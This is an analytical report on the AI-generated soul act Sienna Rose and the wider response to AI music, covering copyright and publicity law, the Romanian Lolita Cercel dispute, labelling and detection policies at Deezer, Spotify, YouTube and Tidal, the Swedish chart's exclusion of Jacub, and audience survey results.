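Dada cites a Canadian survey from spring 2024 in which 85% of Indigenous, Black and other artists of colour reported financial stress, compared with 64% of white artists. Dada acknowledges that the survey didn't consider AI as a cause, but it does suggest why the same loss of income could hurt artists of colour more, since they are more likely to be short of money already. The most specific claim of lost income comes from The American Dollar, an instrumental duo. In a lawsuit from May 2026, the duo blames Suno for a drop of almost 80% in what it earns from licensing. No soul singer has publicly made a comparable claim about Sienna Rose.

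### Copying a style

Defenders of AI music can reply that copyright doesn't protect a style. It covers melodies, lyrics and particular recordings, and American law explicitly allows a new recording to imitate the sound of an old one. Anyone may write a slow soul song with jazz chords and sing it like Alicia Keys. Even Universal and Sony don't currently allege that the songs Suno produces infringe their rights. They object to the copying done during training. The reply is therefore a good defence of how "Into the Blue" sounds, but not of how Suno was trained.

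The law protects a recognisable voice more than a style. In 1988 an American appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over an advert in which another singer imitated her, under the right of publicity, which gives people some control over the commercial use of their identity. In September 2026 a group of musicians used the same right to sue Suno for "encoding musicians' identities into its AI model" (Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026)). Suno says it blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist (Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026)). Such a claim needs an identifiable victim. Jorja Smith's label, FAMM, publicly accused Haven of leading people to believe that the voice on "I Run" was hers, but no singer or label is known to have made a similar complaint about Sienna Rose.

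The law also tends to protect the owners of recordings, who may not be the people who developed the style. Chen (2026) reported in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that in November 2026 the owners of rights to Elvis Presley's music also sued Suno. They can sue over Presley's records, but nobody can sue over what he learned from Black singers.

Morris and Noel don't think the imitation is acceptable just because it's legal. Their argument is about who gets to profit from a tradition, and it has developed further in a dispute in Romania over Lolita Cercel, an AI-generated singer whose videos have had millions of views. Her creator, a graphic designer who calls himself Tom, was inspired by a 1941 book of poems about Roma people by a non-Roma poet. Tom isn't Roma either. He spent four months on the character and says he was open about the AI from the start, according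 to DW's *Virtual Romanian singer goes viral but sparks criticism* (2026).

Tom describes Cercel as "simply a woman from the Balkans". Alex Stan of the Roma Education Fund replies that her name, looks, musical style and references to Romani spiritual practices clearly portray a Roma woman. The activist Alexandra Fin points out that real Roma artists often face contempt while an artificial one succeeds, and says that "the difference is racism". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists the case in its database of AI-related harm, citing alleged damage to Roma musicians' income and reputation (OECD's *AI-Generated Singer in Romania Sparks Racism and Discrimination Debate* (2026)).

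Tom's defence is that art doesn't have to come from personal experience. In a video he made for DW, Cercel remarks that a crime novelist doesn't have to be a murderer. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only Roma people may write about Roma lives, but Stan objects that Cercel seems to offer a platform for Romani music without involving any Romani people. He accepts the Bosnian musician Goran Bregović, who became famous with music influenced by Romani culture, because Bregović worked with Romani musicians for years.

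Heidelberg University's *The ethics and societal implications of an AI Roma singer* adds that audiences get a "cleansed" version of Roma identity, without the history of slavery, genocide and oppression. A similar criticism could be made of Sienna Rose, whose publicity draws on the sound of 1960s soul and whose song titles, such as "Under Your Gentle Sky", suggest only romance. But the lack of struggle in the lyrics is poor evidence of exploitation, because Black soul singers have always recorded plain love songs too.

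Stan's standard is more useful because it depends on what a creator does, not on the creator's race. Tom did badly by that standard because he used software for the work that Bregović had shared with Romani musicians. The operator of Sienna Rose could meet it by naming soul musicians who were paid to work on the songs, but has never named any.

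## How streaming services, charts and record companies responded

In mid-January 2026, Deezer displayed an AI warning on at least one Sienna Rose album, while Spotify showed only a biography of an "anonymous" singer. By early December, most large streaming services had some rule about AI-generated music, and Tidal was about to ban it. The table draws mainly on *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) and *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026).

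| Service | AI label | Recommendations | Payment for fully AI-generated songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Automatic | Excluded | Normal, except for fake streams |
| Qobuz | Yes | Excluded | No rule reported |
| YouTube | On songs, if AI played a significant role | Fewer for low-quality AI music | Advertising money only |
| Spotify | Badge for invented artists, optional song credits | Excluded for most badged profiles and for "slop" | Normal, from 1,000 streams a year |
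| Apple Music | Optional tags from uploaders | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| Amazon Music | No rule reported | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| Tidal | Ban from 9 December | Ban from 9 December | None |
| Bandcamp | Ban since January | Ban since January | None |

### Labels from automatic detection

Deezer uses software to search recordings for artefacts, rather than asking uploaders whether they used AI, and tags albums that contain flagged tracks. It first used the detector in early 2025 and added the tags that June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. Sienna Rose's traceable history begins in September 2025, so the system was already running when the songs arrived.

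In late May 2026, YouTube started labelling videos that contain a lot of AI-generated material, even if the uploader hasn't declared it, according to Ingham's *Label The Slop*. YouTube Music now also labels songs in which AI played a significant role.

Ingham, who founded Music Business Worldwide, argues that YouTube's step ended the excuse that AI music is too hard to detect at scale. Ingham had recently heard a song in a British clothes shop and looked up the act, Sunlashed. Deezer tagged it as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music showed no such label. Anyone who looked up Sienna Rose on both Deezer and Spotify in January could have found the same difference in labelling.

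Detecting AI-generated music at scale is possible, since Deezer has done it for more than a year. How accurate it must be depends on what the service does with the result. Deleting songs requires more accuracy than labelling them, because a wrong label can harm a musician's reputation but leaves the songs available while the musician complains.

On 11 June 2026 Deezer released a tool that scans playlists from rival services for AI music (Dent (2026), in *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*). A Spotify user with "Into the Blue" in a playlist could get a warning from Deezer that Spotify didn't provide. The tool presumably compares the playlist with songs Deezer has already analysed. If so, it would miss any AI songs that Deezer's detector missed. The tool is also good advertising, because it introduces Deezer to other companies' customers and gives them a reason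 to be dissatisfied with their current service.

### Labels that depend on the uploader

Spotify's AI Credits let musicians declare, through their label or distributor, whether AI contributed to a song's lyrics, vocals, instruments or production (iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks*). Apple Music introduced similar "Transparency Tags" for music, lyrics and artwork in 2026.

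An honest declaration can give more detail than a detector. Telisha Jones could state that she writes Xania Monet's lyrics and that AI sings them, while Deezer's tag shows only that the software found AI-generated tracks. But the operator of Sienna Rose, who has never admitted using AI, could leave the credits blank.

Ingham calls this system "an honesty box" and objects that song credits are too hidden to inform listeners. Spotify says it has found people "eager" to be transparent about their use of AI, though that may be true only of those who filled in the credits.

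Distributors could make the declaration compulsory, or check the music themselves. Ingham describes a stalemate in which streaming services and distributors each want the other to apply the label. A distributor that acts alone risks losing customers to a less strict rival. The research company SIQA found that the distributor DistroKid had delivered 75.8% of the 1,551 most popular AI tracks, so a strict rule there would have covered about 1,180 of them.

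Believe, the French company that owns the distributor TuneCore, acted alone in April 2026, when it began using software its founder calls "99% reliable" to automatically block songs from unlicensed generators such as Suno. Believe signed a licence with Suno in September, so its objection was at least partly to Suno's lack of a licence.

Ingham suspects that streaming services also avoid labelling AI music because people enjoy it less when it is labelled. Sarah Wu of Stanford and Kevin Holmes of Reed College ran two experiments with instrumental music. Listeners reported less emotional impact when a piece was labelled "Composer: AI" than when the same piece had a human label. Economists at Kiel and Hamburg found that people would also pay less for music once they knew AI had made it.

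These findings give record companies a reason to want AI music labelled and streaming services a reason to resist labelling it. They don't show what the services' managers think, and other studies of how people react to AI music have had mixed results. In June, Ingham doubted that services obsessed with audience figures would volunteer the full truth. Two months later Spotify announced a visible badge, although it covers less than Ingham wanted.

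### Spotify's badges

Spotify introduced its first badge, "Verified by Spotify", in April 2026. It marks an artist as a real person, and profiles that mainly represent an AI persona can't have it. The badge applies to the artist's profile, so a verified singer could still release a song made with Suno, although CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* describes the badge as showing whether a person or AI created a song.

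Ingham objects that listeners can learn nothing from a missing badge, since many real musicians don't have one. Spotify replies that more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively look for are verified. If so, a missing badge on a popular act is at least a little suspicious. It would have been a weaker clue for Sienna Rose, because much of the act's audience apparently came through recommendations rather than by looking for it.

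The blue tick that VOI saw on the Sienna Rose profile in January meant only that someone had claimed the page. A badge issued under the April rules would have been much more useful, provided that Spotify's checks worked.

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced a second badge, "AI Persona", for invented artists. Musosoup reports that the badge appears on the artist's profile, in search results and beside songs in playlists. Listeners who tap it can see whether the artist disclosed the persona or Spotify applied the label after a review. Artists can appeal. Spotify also planned to let listeners report suspicious profiles.

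According to Fortune, Spotify looks for undeclared "photorealistic AI-generated identities". That depends on whether the artist exists, which a detector can't determine from the sound. Someone who releases AI songs under their own name doesn't need the badge, and an act represented by an obvious cartoon doesn't seem to need it either.

Sienna Rose fits the definition well. The best evidence that the persona is invented is that her face changes between pictures. The badge would be justified even if a real woman had sung every song before Suno changed the voice, because listeners would still be shown a person who doesn't exist.

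### From neutrality to "does not promote"

In January Spotify told the BBC that it neither promoted nor penalised music for being made with AI. The August policy changed this for personas, which Spotify no longer recommends by default. Someone who follows a badged artist may still hear the artist's songs in recommendations.

On 20 October Spotify said it had applied the badge to thousands of profiles and kept more than 50 million "slop" and spam tracks out of recommendations in 2026. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) explains that the filter uses song details, upload patterns, listeners' reactions and outside companies' AI detectors. Over six months, Spotify had adjusted the filter after studying songs that people ignored, rejected or skipped.

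By December the company had told The Guardian that it does not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. This nearly reverses the half of its January statement that said it did not penalise AI music, since the service now withholds recommendations from some of it.

The December statement also goes further than the published rules. Those rules exclude invented artists, spam and low-quality tracks, but not a well-made AI song by a real person, and Spotify can't apply them to an invented artist it hasn't recognised as invented. Sam Duboff, a Spotify policy director, acknowledged in July that it was becoming harder to draw a line between AI music and other music (TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026)). If Spotify can't draw that line, it can't be sure that it never promotes AI music.

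The new policy may not explain why Sienna Rose had only 438,000 monthly listeners in September. Most of that 28-day count would have come after the August announcement, but the act had already had more than six months to lose listeners, and nobody has published figures for that period. The leaked study also suggests that Spotify still hadn't badged the profile by December. Without a badge, the songs would have lost their recommendations only if another filter caught them.

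### The figures of 50 and 75 million tracks

In its clean-up, Spotify deleted 75 million songs and stopped recommending 50 million, many of which may still be on the service. Reports often confuse the two numbers.

| When Spotify gave the figure | Number of tracks | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 75 million | Spam deleted in the previous 12 months |
| July 2026 | More than 75 million | Spam deleted, no period given |
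| October 2026 | More than 75 million | Tracks deleted for serious or repeated violations, no period given |
| October 2026 | More than 50 million | Slop and spam kept out of recommendations in 2026 |

eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* (2025) dates the first announcement to 25 September 2025. If Spotify had deleted another 75 million tracks since then, the total would have been at least 150 million. It is more likely that the company kept repeating an old minimum.

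Several outlets nevertheless presented the deletions as new. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) dated them to earlier in 2026, and *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) later gave the date as October. The headline *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) also makes the deletions sound like part of the October announcement.

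Giella calls all the deleted songs "AI tracks", which goes beyond Spotify's description. Spotify counts mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks as spam, and people can produce all of these without AI. Adding the two numbers together could count some songs twice, because Spotify may have stopped recommending a song before deleting it.

The figure from September 2025 can't include the 45 Sienna Rose tracks the BBC counted, because the first of them appeared three days after the announcement. Spotify hasn't said whether any of those tracks are among the 50 million.

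### Lower payments

YouTube announced on 4 December 2026 that fully AI-generated songs would no longer earn money from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions, though they can still earn advertising revenue. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) quotes the company's aim to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI". YouTube's other reason, according to the headline of Constantin (2026), was that AI music was "pulling money away from human artists".

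Subscription money comes from a shared pool, so excluding AI songs leaves more for everyone else, but it doesn't necessarily compensate the musicians who lost listeners. In the earlier example, the singers Ana, Ben and Cleo share £3,000 for a million plays. If an AI-generated act takes 50,000 of Cleo's plays and the service pays the act, Cleo's income falls from £600 to £450. If the service doesn't pay the act, it divides the £3,000 among the remaining 950,000 plays, and Cleo gets about £474. Most of the £150 that the act would have earned goes to Ana and Ben, who hadn't lost any plays.

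Cleo would benefit more if the service stopped recommending the AI act to her fans. YouTube says it is also limiting such recommendations, but only for "low-quality" AI music. Many listeners thought Sienna Rose's songs were quite good, so the limits might well not apply to the act.

YouTube's payment rule excludes only tracks generated entirely by AI, according to Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*. Songwriters who sketch ideas with AI and producers who use it for mixing still get paid. YouTube would need to decide whether a human lyric, or a human vocal altered by AI, is enough for a track to qualify. Nobody knows who wrote the words to "Into the Blue", and the operator could claim to have written them. Haven's Harrison Walker sang "I Run" before Suno was used to change the voice.

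YouTube is also introducing a tool that finds AI imitations of artists' singing voices. An artist can ask YouTube to remove an imitation or leave it up, but can't yet claim its earnings. All three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, support the tool. It could help a singer in Jorja Smith's position, but probably won't affect Sienna Rose much, since no singer has publicly complained that the act copied her voice.

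Deezer withholds royalties only for fraudulent streams, a narrower penalty than some accounts suggest. It still pays when a real person plays an AI song. Spotify points to its rule that a song must reach 1,000 streams a year to earn royalties, a threshold Sienna Rose's popular songs easily passed.

YouTube doesn't ban AI music outright, partly because it began as a site for users' own uploads. Waleed Diab, who runs its business with record companies, told Flynn that YouTube wants guardrails that still let "potentially new things" grow. A ban would also be awkward because Google, which owns YouTube, has its own AI music generator, Lyria.

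### Bans at Bandcamp and Tidal

On 13 January 2026, Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell music directly to listeners, announced a ban on music made wholly or in substantial part by AI. The company said it was "putting human creativity first".

Earlier in 2026, Tidal labelled AI music and stopped paying royalties on it. On 24 November it announced that it would start deleting all fully AI-generated tracks on 9 December and finish by about the new year. Distributors may no longer deliver such tracks, and Tidal will reject any that still arrive. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, reports that the company will check a song's audio and the information supplied with it.

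Tidal had tagged about 27 million tracks as fully AI-generated, or 6.3% of its catalogue, and attributed 94% of them to Suno. It expects to delete 29 million in total and to reject more than 80,000 submissions a day. In the previous three months, 96% of the tagged tracks had no plays. That is a share of tracks, so it doesn't support Houghton's claim that 96% of listeners ignore AI music. A few popular AI songs could still reach a large share of Tidal's users.

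The statistic also makes the ban's effect on an act like Sienna Rose look smaller than it will be. Deleting songs that nobody plays makes little difference to listeners or to other musicians' income. The remaining 4%, about a million tracks, compete with human singers and presumably include the act's popular songs.

Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French institute for research on sound, supplies Tidal's detector. The company claims 99% accuracy and a false positive rate below 0.02%. Tidal's figures imply a catalogue of about 430 million tracks, of which about 400 million have no AI tag. If Tidal ran the detector on all of these and deleted every track it flagged, a false positive rate of 0.02% would remove about 80,000 human-made songs. Careful human review could reduce that number, but checking millions of flagged tracks would take a lot of work.

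Tidal says it won't act against AI-assisted recordings or songs that AI composed but people recorded, so its ban is narrower than Bandcamp's.

The deletions could also destroy evidence. If Tidal still has traces of Sienna Rose's older albums and the detector flags the music, Tidal may delete one of the last public records of the redhead and the brunette.

### The Swedish chart and Jacub

Sweden's official chart excluded an AI-generated hit in the same month that Sienna Rose made the news. The Swedish branch of IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, made the decision, the BBC reported in January. The folk-pop song, "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you are not mine") by an act called Jacub, led Spotify's own Swedish ranking and had about five million Spotify plays, roughly as many as "Into the Blue".

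The journalist Emanuel Karlsten looked for Jacub and instead found a team connected to a Danish music company. IFPI Sweden then applied its rule that a song made mainly by AI is not eligible for the chart. The team replied that AI was only a tool in a human-controlled creative process.

The Swedish rule's "mainly" is a stricter standard than Tidal's "wholly". The Jacub team could ask Tidal for an exemption by pointing to human work on the recording, but under the Swedish rule it would have to show that people did most of the work. The Swedish decision didn't affect Spotify's own ranking, and a similar rule in the United States wouldn't have removed Sienna Rose from the Viral 50, because that was also Spotify's chart.

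Billboard and the UK's Official Charts Company were slower to exclude AI acts. Xania Monet and Breaking Rust had appeared on Billboard charts, and Eddie Dalton on a British one. *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026) reports that on 29 July the major record companies called for charts around the world to bar AI songs, which suggests that the main charts were not already doing so. Reports on AI music policies from November and early December mention no such rule at either company.

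### What the record companies demanded

Record companies had made labels on AI music their main demand by spring. At the launch of IFPI's annual report in March, Dennis Kooker of Sony Music said that "transparency shouldn't be optional" and asked streaming services to label AI music widely. Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, later said the company was pursuing an industry-wide standard. Victoria Oakley, who leads IFPI, called identifying and labelling AI music the industry's next critical challenge.

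Deezer labels albums, Spotify labels personas and Apple asks about individual parts of a song, so a listener can get three different answers about the same act. A common standard would solve this problem, but it would also have to define AI music, and Tidal and the Swedish chart already disagree on the definition.

The record companies do not oppose AI-generated music in general. Universal and Warner have licensed music to AI song generators. But their record labels compete with unlicensed AI acts for listeners, and marking songs as AI-generated would help those labels. The companies therefore have a financial motive to support the marking, though listeners may still benefit from the information.

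Universal has also sued the distributor DistroKid over what the music site that published Boles's article calls "AI slop". DistroKid asked a court to dismiss the case, the site reported on 5 December.

### Reactions to Sienna Rose and coincidences

No company has named Sienna Rose as the reason for a new policy, and several of the measures came too early to be responses to the project. Deezer already had its detector and labels, and Spotify announced its rules on spam, voice imitation and AI credits on 25 September 2025, before the first uploads in the BBC's count.

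Bandcamp's ban and IFPI Sweden's decision on Jacub coincided with the publicity about Sienna Rose but were not responses to it. Bandcamp published its policy the day before Rolling Stone reported on Sienna Rose, and had probably started writing it earlier. IFPI Sweden was responding to a different song.

Sienna Rose's influence on Spotify's persona badge is harder to judge. The company said listeners disliked profiles that seem human but turn out to represent an AI persona, which was also the complaint about Sienna Rose. But Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) traces Spotify's measures to the Velvet Sundown, and Fortune also uses that band as its example. Sienna Rose was probably one of several cases that made the badge seem necessary.

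Tidal and YouTube gave reasons that had more to do with the number of AI tracks than with Sienna Rose. Tidal cited the share of AI music among the tracks delivered to it and the 65,000 tracks it had removed for suspected impersonation of artists. YouTube wanted to protect the shared subscription money.

### The leaked study

On 7 December 2026 The Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which the newspaper did not name. The study found that popular AI-generated songs, including some with millions of plays, had no AI label on major services. Sienna Rose and the blues act Enlly Blue were among its examples.

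Accounts differ on where Sienna Rose's music carried an AI label. Lee lists five services, including Deezer, where the two acts had no label. Houghton writes that the same release could have a label on one service and none on another. Anadolu Ajansı's *The Guardian*, a Turkish summary, also says that labels were missing on some platforms. These two accounts fit better with the January warnings on Deezer. Lee may mean that each service failed to label at least some of the music.

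The record company has an interest in showing that its demands are necessary, and its method isn't public. But The Guardian also sent the services examples of unlabelled songs and artist pages, and none of the services disputed them in the replies that Houghton reports.

Spotify said it was working on transparency. It labels personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans. By that standard Sienna Rose should have a label, because thousands of people argued about whether it was a real woman. Houghton reports that flagged acts that presented themselves as human still had no label when the article appeared.

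Apple Music said it was asking the labels and distributors involved to check the songs and add tags. This leaves the decision with the companies that had failed to declare the AI music. For Sienna Rose, those companies would presumably include Broke or Nostalgic Records, neither of which has explained who the singer is.

YouTube responded the quickest, adding labels to the songs it had been sent. This doesn't show that it would find other unlabelled songs without a journalist's help.

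Deezer said uploaders can use tools to remove the traces its software looks for, and that a future update would probably catch the flagged songs. The leaked study still rated Deezer the most consistent of the services. Tidal didn't reply. Its ban would make labels unnecessary for songs its detector catches, but any it misses would stay on the service unlabeled.

### Why labels fail

The companies' approaches have different weaknesses, and better detection would fix only some of them. Apple relies on disclosure, which an anonymous operator has good reason to avoid. Deezer relies on audio artefacts, which someone can disguise. Spotify's badge depends on a judgment about the persona, so a service with excellent audio software could still leave the profile unlabelled.

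Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told The Guardian that the services were "very permissive" and relied too much on voluntary disclosure. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, former head of the trade body UK Music, rejected the idea that AI music is too difficult to police and pointed to Deezer, Tidal and YouTube as proof that services can act. Tom Morrison, a British Liberal Democrat MP, called for a national investigation and faster copyright reform.

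Technical difficulty is a poor excuse in the case of Sienna Rose. Deezer publicly identified much of the act's music as AI-generated in January, and newspapers in several countries repeated the finding. In the nearly eleven months since, any service could have reviewed that one profile by hand. The many acts that no newspaper has written about are a harder problem.

### The Deezer and Ipsos survey of November 2026

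Deezer published its second annual survey on AI music on 17 November. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the same eight countries as the year before, including 6,672 who use music streaming services. It asked everyone the general questions, but asked only the streaming users some questions about listening habits.

Four in five respondents agreed services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. In France, 88% wanted labels on fully AI-generated songs and 90% on AI-assisted ones. Across the survey, 60% thought fully AI-generated tracks should not share the major charts with human-made music, close to what the record companies had demanded in July.

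Sixty-nine percent of respondents believed that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, and 67% thought AI could reduce creativity in music production, up three points from 2025. Fifty-four percent expected more low-quality, generic music on streaming services.

Opinion had changed most in the United States, where Sienna Rose had its chart success. There, 37% of people called AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year. The survey doesn't show why, and AI had been in the news for many reasons besides music. In Brazil, 61% called it valuable, compared with 35% across all eight countries.

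People also distinguished between uses of AI. In a question about their favourite artist, 54% said it would be unacceptable to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement. Fewer than half (45%) accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering, which Tidal and YouTube explicitly allow, though some of the rest may have had no opinion.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these results because it sells detection software and its labels distinguish it from larger rivals. It also commissioned the survey, and people are inclined to agree when asked about labels because labels require nothing of them. The wording probably can't explain a four-to-one majority, but the answers don't show whether people would, for example, pay more or change services to get labels.

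They also ask for more than Deezer provides. Deezer automatically tags only music that its software identifies as fully AI-generated, so a song with a human singer and an AI-generated backing track may have no label.
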